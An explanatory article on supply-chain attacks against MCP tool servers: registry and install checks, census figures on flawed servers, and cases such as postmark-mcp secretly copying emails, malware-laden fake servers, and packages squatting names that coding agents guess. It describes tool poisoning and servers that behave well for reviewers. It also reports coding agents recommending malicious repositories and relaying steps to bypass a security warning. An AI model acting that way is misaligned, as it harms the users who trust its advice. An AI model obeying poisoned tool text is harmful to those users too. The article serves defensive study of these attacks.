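# Supply-chain attacks on MCP servers, and why they can be easier than attacking the AI model

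## How an MCP server is published, installed and trusted

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside programs and data. A program that offers tools or data through MCP is called an MCP server, or tool server. With suitable servers, an assistant can search a mailbox, query a company database, edit files or run code in a single conversation. Anyone can publish a server, and it usually runs with the credentials of the person who installed it. This leaves users open to supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software or services they chose to trust. An attacker who controls a popular MCP server may gain access to its users' mail and files without defeating the AI model.

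Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released the protocol on 25 November 2024, after two of its employees, David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers, created it. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) says it was needed because every new data source required its own custom connection, which left even capable models cut off from the systems where people keep their data. Competitors adopted it too. TechInformed reported that Anthropic counted ChatGPT, Cursor, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Visual Studio Code among the products using it. The project is now part of the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation, according to noze's *MCP 2026-07-28* (2026). In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of their main software kits, which developers use to build servers and applications.

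### What the host, client, server and model each do

The host is the AI application, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. It holds the conversation, asks the user for permission and controls which connections to open. For each server, the host creates a client, a small component that connects only to that server. The server offers tools, which are functions with a name, a description and a set of parameters, and it can also supply data and ready-made prompts. The model only reads and writes text, so it cannot run a tool itself. It writes out the tool's name and the values to pass to it, and the host makes the call through the client.

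One design principle in the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) is that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into one another. The host keeps the servers separate, but the same model receives all their tool descriptions. In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, Li and Gao (2025) studied four hosts and found that each request to the model contained the host's instructions, a list of every available tool from every server, and the conversation so far. In a March post, the Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) observed that users routinely combine tools from several servers in one session, so the risk belongs to the session and not to any single server. For example, a mail server that is safe on its own may not be safe when used alongside a weather server of unknown origin.

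### Publishing and listing

Suppose a developer with the GitHub account "alice" has written the weather server used as the example in the Model Context Protocol publishing tutorial. She uploads the code to npm, a package registry where anyone can download JavaScript code (PyPI is the Python equivalent). She then lists the server in an MCP registry, a public list of servers that mostly points to code or addresses elsewhere. The Model Context Protocol maintainers opened the official registry as a preview in September 2025, and its documentation warns of possible breaking changes or data resets before general release.

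Alice's entry is a short file with the server's name, the npm package behind it, instructions for starting it and a description of at most 100 characters. The registry software checks that she controls the name. Under the Model Context Protocol rules for publishers, a GitHub login entitles her to names that begin with io.github.alice, and a company can claim a name based on its web domain by placing a proof in the domain's records or on its website. The software also checks that the package on npm contains the same server name, so a stranger cannot list Alice's package as his own. For servers that exist only at a web address, the registry verifies the name but not that the publisher controls the address.

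Neither check examines what the code does. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, scanning is left to package registries such as npm and PyPI, and to the marketplaces that copy the registry's entries. Socket, a company that sells software-security tools, quoted the registry maintainer Tadas Antanavicius as deferring source-code scanning and countermeasures against tool poisoning (hiding instructions to the model in a tool's description) to later versions. In Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy*, the maintainers advise consumers to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". They remove malware and spam but leave up servers with security vulnerabilities.

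Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025) warn in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* that users may assume a listed server has been vetted. All three work for companies that sell security or MCP products, but the policy supports their warning. A verified name shows only that whoever holds Alice's account published the entry.

Among the other lists, Smithery hosts the servers' files, while mcp.so, MCP Market, MCP Store and Pulse MCP mostly link to GitHub repositories or personal sites, according to Li and Gao. GitHub also runs a registry. To be included, a publisher lists the server in the official registry and then sends a request by email, according to GitHub's *How to find, install, and manage MCP servers*. Servers don't have to be listed anywhere, so a user who finds a package name in a blog post or a repository's instructions can install it directly, without any of the registry's checks.

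### Installing and starting

A user can install an MCP server by adding a few lines to a configuration file. The Model Context Protocol project's guide for Claude Desktop uses a server that manages files as its example. The user adds an entry with a label, a command, the package's name and the folders that the server may use. The command is npx, which downloads a package from npm and runs it in one step (uvx does this for Python). An extra option answers yes in advance when npx asks whether to install the package. The user then restarts Claude Desktop, which runs the command. *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that most hosts start the server again at every launch without asking the user anything further.

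The entry in that guide names a package but no version. Anthropic's quickstart for its coding agent, Claude Code, has users add a browser-control server with a single command that requests the latest version. In both cases the user approves a package name, and the publisher decides what code is delivered under that name.

Some hosts reduce installation to one click on a link that contains the command to run. Delimarsky (2025) explained in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* how such links could run an attacker's command without the user seeing it. The rules for hosts now require a dialog that shows the full command, warns the user and waits for approval. This helps against a hostile command but much less against a hostile package, because the commands for good and bad packages both consist of a runner followed by a package name.

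The strongest check at this stage applies only to MCPB files, ready-built bundles that developers store on GitHub or GitLab. Model Context Protocol's *Package Types* requires the registry entry for an MCPB file to include its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The MCP host verifies the hash before installing the file, but the registry does not. A match proves that the user has the file the publisher listed, so the check protects against tampering between the publisher and the user but not against a dishonest publisher.

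### Choosing and calling a tool

Once the server is running, the client requests a list of its tools. In the example from Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the reply contains a weather tool with a one-line description and a single parameter, a city name or zip code. A tool's name, description and parameter definitions are its metadata, which the host adds to the list it sends to the model. When the user asks about the weather in New York, the model matches the question to the description and outputs a call with the tool's name and the city. The host passes the call to the server, the server returns a temperature and a note on the clouds, and the model uses this to answer the user.

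Before a tool is first used, the model has only its metadata, which the server's author wrote. Nothing in the exchange ensures that the description matches what the code does. Tools can also carry annotations, which are optional notes on how they behave. The specification requires hosts to treat these as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but this leaves open how a host should decide which servers to trust.

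Human approval is the main check that remains. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person be able to refuse any tool call. The hosts that Li and Gao examined ask the user before each call by default, but also offer modes that skip this step. The hosts check little else. In one experiment, the model output the name of a tool that no longer existed and appeared only in the conversation history, and the host invoked it anyway. Li and Gao ran five trials for each pairing of host and model, enough to show that this can happen but too few to reliably estimate how often.

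Approval prompts also fail to stop a simpler attack, because they appear only when the model tries to call a tool. A local server is an ordinary program whose code runs as soon as the host starts it, so a malicious package can copy files before the user sees any prompt.

The specification also lets a server change its list of tools after the user has approved it. The US National Security Agency warns in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) that a server the user already trusts can often gain new abilities or new access to data without fresh consent. Security researchers call it a rug pull when a server behaves well until people trust it and then turns hostile.

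### What a local server can reach and what a remote server sees

A local server runs on the user's own machine. The configuration for the file server in the Claude Desktop guide lists two folders, Desktop and Downloads, but the guide warns that the server runs with the permissions of the user's account and can do anything to files that the user could do by hand. The folder list is only an instruction to the program, so a malicious server could ignore it and read source code, private keys or the access tokens that other programs have saved to disk.

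A local server often receives credentials without having to search for them. Many servers need a key for the service they connect to, and the configuration file supplies it as an environment variable, a named value that a program receives when it starts. A local server for sending mail, for example, holds a key to the mail account. It can normally open network connections too, so it can send away whatever it finds. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends that hosts run local servers in a sandbox, an environment with restricted access to files and the network. Hosts don't have to follow this advice, but they must show the consent dialog for one-click installation.

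A remote server runs on someone else's machine, and the host connects to it at a web address. It cannot open the user's files directly, but it sees the values the model passes in each call, the credentials the user has granted it, and everything those credentials unlock, which can be a lot. The NSA analysts describe users of GitHub's MCP server giving its tools blanket access to act for them in both private and public repositories. The model may also have local tools, so a remote server can try to reach the user's files indirectly by returning text that gets the model to use them.

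A local package leaves a copy that someone can inspect, but the user of a remote server sees only its replies. Schneider stresses in *Why MCP security is different* that the operator of a remote server can change its tool list at any moment without any action by the user. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, a local server typically serves one client, while a remote server typically serves many. An attacker who gains control of a remote server can therefore reach all of its users at once.

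### Hostile, hijacked and flawed servers

Errico and colleagues define supply-chain adversaries as people who control or compromise the servers that users install. Controlling a server is different from compromising one, and a server with an honest mistake is a third case.

A server is hostile from the start when an attacker publishes it, even if the attacker keeps early versions harmless to attract users. Errico and colleagues cite an unofficial server for the email service Postmark that secretly copied every message sent through it to attackers. Such a server can pass every check from registry to host because the attacker does own the name and did publish the package.

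A hijacked server is a genuine server that an attacker has taken over. Li and Gao found that configuration examples on mcp.so could expose server owners' access tokens, which would let an attacker alter the server. They also found that an attacker could register GitHub names that developers had given up but registries still linked to. Even careful users who chose the right server are exposed, because the name they checked may now belong to somebody else.

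A flawed server has an honest owner but contains a bug that harms users directly or gives an attacker an opening. Errico and colleagues mention the work-management company Asana, whose MCP server had a bug that exposed data across customers' accounts. Such a bug is not a supply-chain attack unless someone exploits it. Always installing the newest version protects users of a flawed server, because the owner fixes the bug with an update, but it endangers users of a hijacked server, where the update may deliver the attack.

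Attackers have four ways into this chain. They can publish a fake server under a plausible name and wait for users or coding agents to pick it. They can take over a genuine server by compromising its owner's accounts or the process that builds its releases. They can put their code into a dependency, which is another package the server needs. The package runner installs it along with the server, even though the user's configuration doesn't list it. Or they can attack a platform that many servers share, such as a registry that also hosts servers, and reach the users of all of them.

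## How many public MCP servers there are, and who checks them

Four counts of public MCP servers from mid-2026 all fall between 21,000 and 23,000, though they measure different things. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) found 21,643 servers in the official MCP registry in August. Nordic APIs' *10 Interesting MCP Statistics* puts the directory mcp.so at more than 21,000. Dominion Observatory's *The State of MCP* (2026) gives 22,561 for June, after merging duplicates across the major registries. In May, Censys, a company that scans the internet, found about 21,000 addresses that appeared to run MCP, according to *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026).

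These figures count different things, so they agree only by chance. One server can be listed in several directories, and merging the duplicates gives the number of distinct servers. Some of those servers no longer work, and many that do have no users. An attacker needs servers that people use, which are much harder to count than listings.

### What the directories count

Published totals for the official registry vary widely. Digital Applied's *MCP Server Ecosystem Tracker* (2026), compiled by a marketing agency, put the total at about 2,000 servers on 25 May, while the news aggregator gentic.news reported 9,652 for the previous day. The lower figure probably repeats an older count. Kraishan counted 21,643 servers directly by reading every page of the registry's public interface. Even so, the registry may lack well-known servers. Its April charter (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lists including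 most popular public servers as a goal and sets no date for the end of the preview.

Glama, a company that also sells hosting for MCP servers, runs the largest directory. Its *Popular MCP Servers* listed 17,757 servers on 24 February 2026. Glama listed 20,944 in early April, 82,574 by early September and 122,052 in mid-November, when it also listed 47,260 "connectors", its word for remote servers that other people run. Glama copies everything in the official registry, but that can explain only part of the growth. Glama's description of its methods does not explain the rest, which could as easily come from wider collection or a new way of counting as from new servers.

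Other lists are much shorter. GitHub listed 790 servers in mid-November, up from about 65 in January according to Descope, a company that sells login software. Smithery's *MCP Servers* showed 1,913 in June, although Digital Applied had reported about 7,300 for Smithery a few weeks earlier. Innvesti, a website that compares directories, puts PulseMCP's total at more than 16,820. Combining lists gives larger totals, such as the 67,057 entries that Li and Gao collected from six registries in 2025.

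| Counted | Number | Date in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listings on Glama, without connectors | 122,052 | November | Glama |
| Listings on mcp.so, by its own count | about 21,895 | mid-year | Innvesti |
| Listings in the official registry | 21,643 | August | Kraishan |
| Listings on PulseMCP | over 16,820 | mid-year | Innvesti |
| Listings on Smithery | 1,913 | June | Smithery |
| Listings on GitHub | 790 | November | GitHub |
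| Distinct servers across major registries | 22,561 | June | Dominion Observatory |
| Internet addresses that appear to run MCP | about 21,000 | May | Censys, in Padilla |
| Remote servers that answered a test | 640 | July | Padilla |

### Which servers work, and which have users

Guo and colleagues crawled six marketplaces in 2025 and found more than half of the listed projects invalid or of low value, as Kraishan reports. The official registry did better on the one comparable measure. Of the 17,190 servers that named a usable GitHub address, 2,548 (about 15%) pointed to a repository that no longer existed. But this counts only dead links, while Guo and colleagues also judged whether a project had any value, so their stricter standard may account for much of the difference.

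Researchers can test remote servers more directly, because anyone can contact them. In July 2026 Padilla, an independent security researcher, used a program called Petrel to gather candidate addresses from eleven sources, including package registries, MCP directories, internet scanners and public logs of website certificates. Petrel then sent each address the opening message of an MCP session and counted the server as live only if it gave a valid reply. In the last of four runs, 296 of about 4,110 candidates passed. The four runs together confirmed 640 distinct servers. That is a minimum, because Petrel did not confirm servers that answered with a login error, and a separate study by Zhou and colleagues had reached 7,973 live servers.

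Of 464 servers confirmed live on 21 July, 193 no longer answered three days later. Padilla attributes this to temporary test deployments, restarts and developers' laptops going offline. Some of the loss may come from the scan itself, since the number of confirmed servers more than tripled between 18 and 21 July while the list of candidates grew by only 13%. Only nine of the 41 servers that Padilla rated critical stopped answering, so the riskiest servers seem to have stayed online longer than the rest.

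Padilla then tested 414 of the live servers for weaknesses and confirmed 68 by hand. The most quoted result is that 91.8% lacked OAuth, a standard way for a user to grant a program limited access. That figure is partly due to the sample, because Padilla tested only servers that were open to anyone. Servers can also use other forms of login. On 21 July, 106 of the 464 confirmed servers, about 23%, offered tools that anyone could call without a credential.

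There is no reliable count of MCP servers in use. According to Nordic APIs, PulseMCP estimates that people downloaded local servers 67 million times in April 2026, which is more than one download per developer worldwide. Downloads overstate the number of users, because automated build systems fetch packages repeatedly and a package runner may fetch one again on every new machine. MCP's co-creator gave a figure of 110 million monthly downloads in April, reported by Digital Applied (2026), but it counts downloads of the software kits for developers, not servers.

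Smithery publishes a count for each server, which its *Registry* defines as the total number of times anyone has connected to that server. In June a server for the betting market Polymarket had 74,994 connections, and one for the search company Exa had 57,173. One automated agent that reconnects every hour would add more than 8,000 a year, so far fewer people could be using these servers than the totals suggest. AgentNDX, a small directory, estimates that between 1,300 and 2,000 servers are in active production use. It cites download counts, code changes and install commands but gives no calculation, so the estimate is little more than an informed guess.

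### What a census of the official registry found

Most studies of MCP security test a few attacks or sample a few marketplaces. Kraishan, a researcher at Texas Tech University, tried to cover the whole official registry as of August 2026, which held 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records. Source code was available from GitHub for 14,353 of the servers, about two thirds. A scanner searched that code for 31 text patterns, grouped into eight classes, that often accompany a weakness.

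Such a scanner makes many mistakes, because harmless code can contain patterns that look dangerous. To measure the error, Kraishan labelled 414 items by hand (the match with Padilla's 414 servers is a coincidence). Of these, 294 were findings, 42 from each of the seven classes in which the scanner found anything. The other 120 were files in which it found nothing.

The largest class, unauthenticated network exposure, shows how the correction works. It covers code that accepts connections from any machine or website, or that turns off login. The scanner flagged 1,373 of the 14,353 servers, or 9.57%. Kraishan judged 30 of the 42 sampled findings in this class to be real. The corrected share is therefore:

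(1,373 ÷ 14,353) × (30 ÷ 42) = 6.83%

The correction matters much more for command injection, a flaw that lets outside input run as a command on the machine. Only 7 of 42 findings were real, which cuts the share from 1.06% to 0.18%. Token passthrough, in which a server forwards its caller's credential to another service, comes to 0.54%. These three are the classes that Kraishan rates as high-severity and in which the scanner found cases. Their shares add up to about 7.6% of scanned servers, down from 11.14% before the correction.

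One person did all the labelling, and the estimates are imprecise because they rest on only 42 findings per class. The range for network exposure, for example, is 5.4% to 7.9%. Kraishan describes the corrected values as lower bounds because they correct for false alarms but not for weaknesses the scanner missed. Two of the 120 unflagged files contained a real problem. If the other unflagged files resemble them, about 4,000 of the 248,817 scanned files contain a problem the scanner missed, nearly as many as the 4,719 findings it reported. Two cases are too few for a firm estimate, but 7.6% could be well below the true figure.

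The 7.6% figure is for flawed servers, not hostile ones. The scanner looked for careless code, so it could miss malicious code that was carefully written. Of the eight classes of flaw, unpinned dependencies are the closest to a supply-chain risk. These are dependencies for which the server's developer did not specify an exact version. After correction, they affect 2.75% of scanned servers. Kraishan rates them as low severity because they cause no harm until someone publishes a bad version.

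### No obvious tool poisoning

The scanner found no tool poisoning in the 14,353 servers, although this is the attack MCP security researchers discuss most. Kraishan calculates that, at 95% confidence, the true rate of obvious poisoning is at most 0.03%. That limit is probably too low, because the scanner could extract tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories. Applying the same formula to those 4,238 gives an upper limit of about 0.09%, which is still small.

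The patterns also catch only plainly worded instructions, not disguised ones, as Kraishan acknowledges. More importantly for supply-chain attacks, the census examined the code on GitHub, while users install a package from npm or PyPI or connect to a running service. An attacker could deceive reviewers by keeping the GitHub copy clean.

Padilla tested live servers and reported findings in the tool-poisoning category on 47 of 414, but that category is broader than the one in the census. It includes, for example, servers that changed their tool definitions during a session. Padilla also warns that the counts for each category are estimates and that the tests still need calibration. Together, the two studies suggest that openly hostile tool descriptions are rare in published code, but they don't show how often live servers contain subtler ones.

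### Popularity as a sign of safety

Users who cannot read code often look at a project's stars, which GitHub users give to repositories they like. Most MCP servers have too few stars for this to be much help. The median server in Kraishan's census had one star, and 7,156 had none. The correlation between stars and the number of findings was 0.008, indistinguishable from zero.

Popularity does help a little at the top. The scanner flagged 7.5% of the most-starred tenth of servers for a high-severity weakness, compared with 18.6% of the second-lowest tenth. But 7,156 servers have no stars, and they make up all of the two lowest tenths, so popularity can't explain any difference between those two groups. The star counts therefore don't support Kraishan's suggestion that servers near the bottom are visible enough for people to deploy them but not enough to attract reviewers.

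Stars matter more in a statistical model that also accounts for code size and age. In that model, the odds of a high-severity finding for a server with 1,000 stars are roughly a fifth of those for an otherwise identical server with none. But popular servers tend to be larger, and the odds nearly double each time the number of files grows by a factor of about 2.7. Stars, size, age, recent maintenance and licence together explain only a small part of where the weaknesses are. Many stars show that other people like a server, but give very little evidence of whether they examined it.

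### Servers that change after users have chosen them

Kraishan could also compare versions, because the registry records each one. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed the description, package or web address they advertise, and 40.6% had at least one silent change, in which the description or destination changed but the server's identifiers stayed the same.

The 40.6% figure is less alarming than it sounds because most silent changes were edits to the server's description, which 36.4% of these servers had made. This description is the short text shown in the registry, not the tool descriptions that the model reads. The registry does not store tool definitions, so a publisher could rewrite all of them without leaving a trace there. The census may therefore make harmless edits look serious while missing the changes that matter most to a user's safety.

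Half of the servers that changed did so on the day they first appeared. Kraishan concludes that a review at installation goes out of date almost immediately, although many same-day changes may be publishers correcting their first attempt. Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a high-severity finding. Kraishan favors the explanation that careless development causes both.

A move to another host, the machine name in a web address, is the change with the clearest security meaning. The census found 370 servers, or 4.2% of those with several versions, whose remote address had moved to a different host while the registry name stayed the same. Kraishan assumes that most were ordinary migrations.

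The registry cannot tell whether the account's owner or a thief published an update. Suppose Alice moves her remote weather server to a cheaper cloud provider, logs in with her GitHub account, and publishes a new version with the new address. Now suppose a thief uses her GitHub login to publish a version that points to the thief's own machine. In both cases the registry receives a valid login, a name that belongs to that login, a new version number and a new address. It checks that the publisher controls the account, which is true of both Alice and the thief.

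StackOne, a software vendor, describes a registry rule that narrows this gap by requiring a remote server's address to be on the domain its publisher has verified. This makes it harder to send a company's users to an unrelated domain. The rule does little to help Alice's users, because a name based on a GitHub account has no company domain to compare with the address.

Old versions remain available for comparison because Model Context Protocol rules prevent publishers from editing or deleting published records. But nothing in the protocol notifies users when a server's address changes. A host that looks up the server by its registry name may start sending requests and credentials to the new address, while a host configured with the address itself keeps using the old one. Kraishan recommends that hosts store the address a user first approved and ask for approval again when it changes.

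### Who checks the publisher, and who checks the code

The official registry checks who controls a server's name and package, and this check has failed at least once. Fluid Attacks' *Insecure functionality In github.com/modelcontextprotocol/registry* describes a flaw from May 2026 that affected container images, which bundle a program with the files it needs to run. When the store that held an image was refusing requests because of heavy traffic, the registry software skipped the ownership check, so a publisher could list somebody else's image under their own name. The flaw was rated low severity.

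The registry's maintainers act on bad content mostly after someone complains. The Model Context Protocol terms of service forbid malware, even for research, and listings that falsely imply a link with another organisation. Community members can report such entries, and the maintainers can then remove them from public view, as Model Context Protocol explained at the launch. This doesn't remove the package itself, so anyone who finds a malicious server is supposed to report it to both the package registry that stores the code and the MCP registry that lists it.

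According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, hosts should use marketplaces, which copy the official registry at regular intervals, such as every hour, instead of reading the registry directly. How much checking a user gets therefore depends on the marketplace.

Glama describes the most extensive checks. People who submit a server must show that they can change its source repository. Glama then builds the server, runs it in isolation and watches for suspicious behaviour, such as reading private keys or contacting unexpected machines. It repeats this after every code change. For remote servers, it compares tool definitions between visits and looks for new instructions aimed at the model, a change the official registry cannot record. Glama reviews findings of malice internally and lists lesser concerns on the server's page.

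This description of the service comes from Glama itself. Glama tests remote servers through accounts that their operators supply, so a dishonest operator could recognise the test account and make the server behave well for it. People can also still install a server by its package name after Glama removes it from its list.

Smithery marks some servers as "verified", but its documentation does not explain what verification involves. Users do not seem to treat the mark as essential. In June, a research assistant server without it had 25,619 connections, more than several verified servers from well-known companies.

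## Fake servers published under plausible names

Publishing a fake server under a plausible, unclaimed name is the easiest way into the MCP supply chain, because the attacker needs neither a stolen password nor a software flaw.

Most of the evidence comes from companies that sell security products. Other researchers can check their claims about a package's code, but the companies' estimates of how many people the package harmed are much harder to check, and some fit badly with the published dates and download counts.

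### What each step asks of the attacker

Choosing a name takes some research but no money. *npx Confusion* reports that when Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido tried to register several names, npm rejected those that were too similar to existing packages. But that check does not block a name that resembles nothing on npm, even if it is the obvious name for a well-known company's server. Attackers can also use small differences in spelling. UpGuard, another security company, found that near-identical MCP server names most often differ only in capitalization.

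Copying the code is easy too. Many MCP servers are open source, so an attacker can copy a whole server, and if the copy works, its users have no reason to inspect the code. According to Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025), publishing on npm requires only an account and a single command. Getting into a directory takes little more effort, since some directories collect servers automatically and others accept submissions.

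Getting anyone to install the fake server is harder. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, notes that developers generally avoid packages that are brand new or have few downloads. The attacker's main work is therefore making the package look established, and attackers have spent anywhere from two days to several months doing this.

### The postmark-mcp case

Companies use Postmark to send emails such as password resets and receipts. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*, a Postmark employee wrote an MCP server called postmark-mcp, and the code was public on GitHub. Postmark had not published it on npm, so the name was available there.

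The news site The Hacker News reported that on 15 September 2025 a developer with no connection to the project uploaded a copy to npm under the same name. The account did not look suspicious. It maintained 31 other packages, and Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, describes its owner as a software engineer in Paris who used a real name and had a history of legitimate projects.

The early versions worked normally. On 17 September the developer released version 1.0.16, in which the only change was a line that secretly copied (BCC) every email sent through the server to the developer's own address. Google's security team reported the same version and behavior in OSV's *Malicious code in postmark-mcp (npm)* (2025), an entry in a public database of vulnerable and malicious packages.

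Suppose a user with this version asks an assistant to email an invoice to a customer. The model writes a call to the email tool with the customer's address, a subject and some text. The host shows the user the call, which lists one recipient, and the user approves it. The server then adds the second address, sends the email and reports success. Neither the user nor the model sees the extra recipient, so even a more careful user or a more capable model would not have noticed it at this point.

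Koi published its findings on 25 September. It had asked the developer for an explanation and received none. The developer deleted the package from npm, which stopped new installations but left existing copies on users' machines.

Postmark said that it "had absolutely nothing to do with this package or the malicious activity". It had not published its MCP server on npm before the incident, and its own service was unaffected. It told users to remove the package, check their email logs and consider changing any credentials they had sent by email.

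### How many people it affected

Nobody has published a count of victims. The Hacker News gives a total of 1,643 downloads, which is the only measured figure. Koi's larger numbers come from a chain of assumptions that it openly calls a guess. It started from 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that 20% were in active use, and treated each of those as a separate organisation sending 10 to 50 emails a day:

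1,500 × 20% = 300 organisations

300 × 10 to 50 emails = 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day

The figure of 1,500 is doubtful as a weekly download rate. The package had been on npm for only ten days when Koi reported it, so that is nearly all the downloads it ever had. The 20% is an assumption, and one organisation can download a package many times.

Many of the downloads may have been automatic. Eriksen found that each new release of an npm package draws 60 to 100 downloads from security scanners and from services that copy the registry. Koi counted 15 clean versions, and secure.software's *postmark-mcp* lists version 1.0.18, which suggests about 18 releases. At Eriksen's rate, 18 releases would produce between 1,080 and 1,800 downloads without any users, a range that includes the actual total. The download count is therefore not evidence of hundreds of victims. This estimate doesn't rule out victims,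 because Eriksen measured other packages and scanners may treat a rapid series of releases differently.

Dave Ferguson of the security company ReversingLabs suggested the attack may have been only a test, because the genuine project had just two stars on GitHub. The attack still shows that one line of code is enough to divert a company's email. It could have affected anywhere from zero to a few hundred organisations.

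### Why a rug pull works

postmark-mcp is the standard example of a rug pull, which works because users judge a server when they install it and its publisher can change it later. A developer who read the npm package on 16 September would have found nothing wrong with it. If the user's configuration named the package without a version, the host could start running the bad release without any action by the user. Users who had pinned an earlier version, meaning that they had fixed exactly which version could be installed, would have kept the clean code.

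The bad version came only two days after the package was uploaded, which doesn't fit Koi's account of trust built up over months as the package became part of developers' daily work. Fifteen releases in two days may have made the package look mature, because a version number such as 1.0.15 suggests a long history to anyone who doesn't check the dates. A patient attacker could wait much longer, but would have to maintain a working server in the meantime.

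Attackers can also publish a server that is malicious from its first version. *3 Malicious MCP servers found on PyPI* (Korolevski, 2025) describes three packages, downloaded about 1,600 times in total, that gave the attacker remote control of the user's machine. Their documentation said that the server ran system commands and connected to a given address when it started. Korolevski, a researcher at the software company JFrog, suspects that the attacker disclosed this to make it look like an ordinary feature. The tactic is plausible because many genuine MCP servers also run commands.

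### Building a false reputation

The attackers behind a fake server for the Oura ring, a wearable health tracker, spent more time on it. An OpenAI engineer had written a genuine server that lets an assistant read the ring's sleep and readiness data. Straiker's *SmartLoader Clones Oura Ring MCP to Deploy Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes how the attackers first made a harmless copy of it, surrounded by more copies from other GitHub accounts. About a month later, they published a version with malware under a new account, listed some of the earlier accounts as contributors, and submitted it to directories including MCP Market.

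The source code matched the genuine project, but the download contained one extra file, a disguised script. The script installed StealC, a program that collects saved passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. This is strong evidence that the server was hostile. The evidence that the supporting accounts were fake is weaker. Straiker relied on their creation dates and similar activity, but accounts of real developers copying a popular project could show the same patterns. Straiker writes that the campaign exposed thousands of people but gives no count of installations.

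In July 2026 Island, which sells a web browser for businesses, described a much larger operation that used the same malware. Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) counts about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories. More than 800 of them posed as MCP servers or as Skills, which are sets of instructions that an AI agent can load. Island found more than 600 listings for these fakes on public directories, including Glama and mcp.so. Some directories had copied the attackers' installation instructions, along with the link to the malware.

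These attackers often did not bother to copy a server. One repository advertised an MCP server with 263 tools for the data platform Databricks, but the download contained a small launcher, a program for running scripts and a disguised script, with no server. Victims would soon notice that the promised tools were missing, but the malware would already have run.

Island also reports more than 14 million downloads across about 200 repositories in the whole operation, but it gives no separate total for the fake MCP servers. The three examples it names are a tool for reading web pages, a résumé reader and an image generator.

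### MIOU: malware that runs before any tool call

In November 2026 the security company Apiiro reported a campaign it calls MIOU. Two of its fake servers were disguised as tools for users of the cryptocurrency exchanges Lighter and Aster, whose traders earn points towards token giveaways. The servers supposedly checked a wallet's trading volume, points and eligibility. A user had to copy one from GitHub and add it to a host such as Claude, Cursor or Cline.

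The attack began as soon as the host started the server. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes Apiiro's test on an isolated Windows machine. The server's main function launched a hidden task, which fetched an encrypted file about 18 seconds later and ran it in memory. On a later start it reached the same point in about 7 seconds. This happened before the model called any tool, and so before any approval prompt. The attackers planted no instructions for the model and exploited no flaw in the host.

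The encrypted file held Beretta, a previously unreported program that steals browser data, wallet files and saved passwords. Earlier reports had identified it as StealC, but Apiiro says its encryption and settings format are different. The attack also installed a clipboard hijacker, which replaces cryptocurrency addresses the user copies with one of 23 addresses belonging to the attackers, so a user who doesn't check the address after pasting it sends the money to them.

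Those 23 addresses had received about $49,900, at 16 November prices. Apiiro left out transfers between the attackers' own wallets, but some of the remaining money may not have come from victims. The total also excludes whatever the attackers took through stolen passwords or keys. Apiiro found three other wallets that were emptied within three minutes of receiving just enough money to cover the transaction fees, which suggests that the attackers held the keys to them.

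MIOU as a whole was profitable, but it is not possible to say how much of the $49,900 came from MCP servers. MIOU had 36 live repositories when Apiiro reported it, and only two were MCP servers, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026). The others included trading bots and wallet tools. An equal split across the 36 repositories would put the two servers' share at about $2,800, but there is no reason to think the split was equal. The first payments also arrived in February, before the campaign's earliest documented wave in April.

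The campaign also shows how attackers can make an unknown project look popular. Apiiro examined 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or commented on the repositories, and 1,222 looked like part of a batch that one operator created. An automated program made 26,407 of the 26,511 recorded code changes, so the projects seemed active. A MIOU repository came first in 18 of 54 searches that a developer might try on GitHub.

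This makes the stars that users rely on even less reliable. Most legitimate MCP servers have so few stars that a handful of fake ones is enough to lift a hostile server above them. A scanner for npm or PyPI would not have caught MIOU, because the attackers published only on GitHub. GitHub had removed 17 of the repositories by 26 November, but the attackers were still adding new ones two days later.

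### Coding agents as the ones who choose

People increasingly leave the search for a server to a coding agent. Island asked Gemini and ChatGPT for a free MCP server for the retailer Walmart, and both listed the same malicious repository first, although it had only five stars. When asked for a Skill, Claude Code recommended a genuine one but also passed on the installation steps for a malicious alternative, including how to click past a Windows security warning. In other runs, it examined the malicious repository more closely and refused to recommend it. Island presented these as examples and did not report a failure rate, and in all of them a person still had to follow the advice.

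An agent that installs software itself can supply a package name from memory instead of searching for it. This is risky on npm, where many official packages have a scope, a prefix that only its owner can publish under. The official GitHub server was published as @modelcontextprotocol/server-github. An agent that remembers only that GitHub has an MCP server might guess mcp-server-github, an unscoped name that anyone could register.

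The package runner npx can install a package based on such a guess. *npx Used Confusion and It's Super Effective* (2026), by the security research firm Lupin & Holmes, traces the steps in npx's code. Given a bare name, npx first looks for a command or package of that name on the user's machine, including its own store of earlier downloads. If it finds nothing, it downloads and runs the package of that name from the public registry. npx normally asks the user to confirm first, but when there is no interactive terminal, as is common with agents and automated systems, it prints a warning and proceeds.

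In June 2026 somebody registered ten npm packages whose names were mcp-server- followed by fetch, figma, git, github, notion, postgres, redis, sentry, sequential-thinking or supabase. According to OSV's *Malicious code in mcp-server-git (npm)* (2026), that package's documentation said its author had claimed the name to catch requests from AI coding agents and developer tools. When installed, the packages sent the computer's name, the current folder and a few technical details to an address the author controlled.

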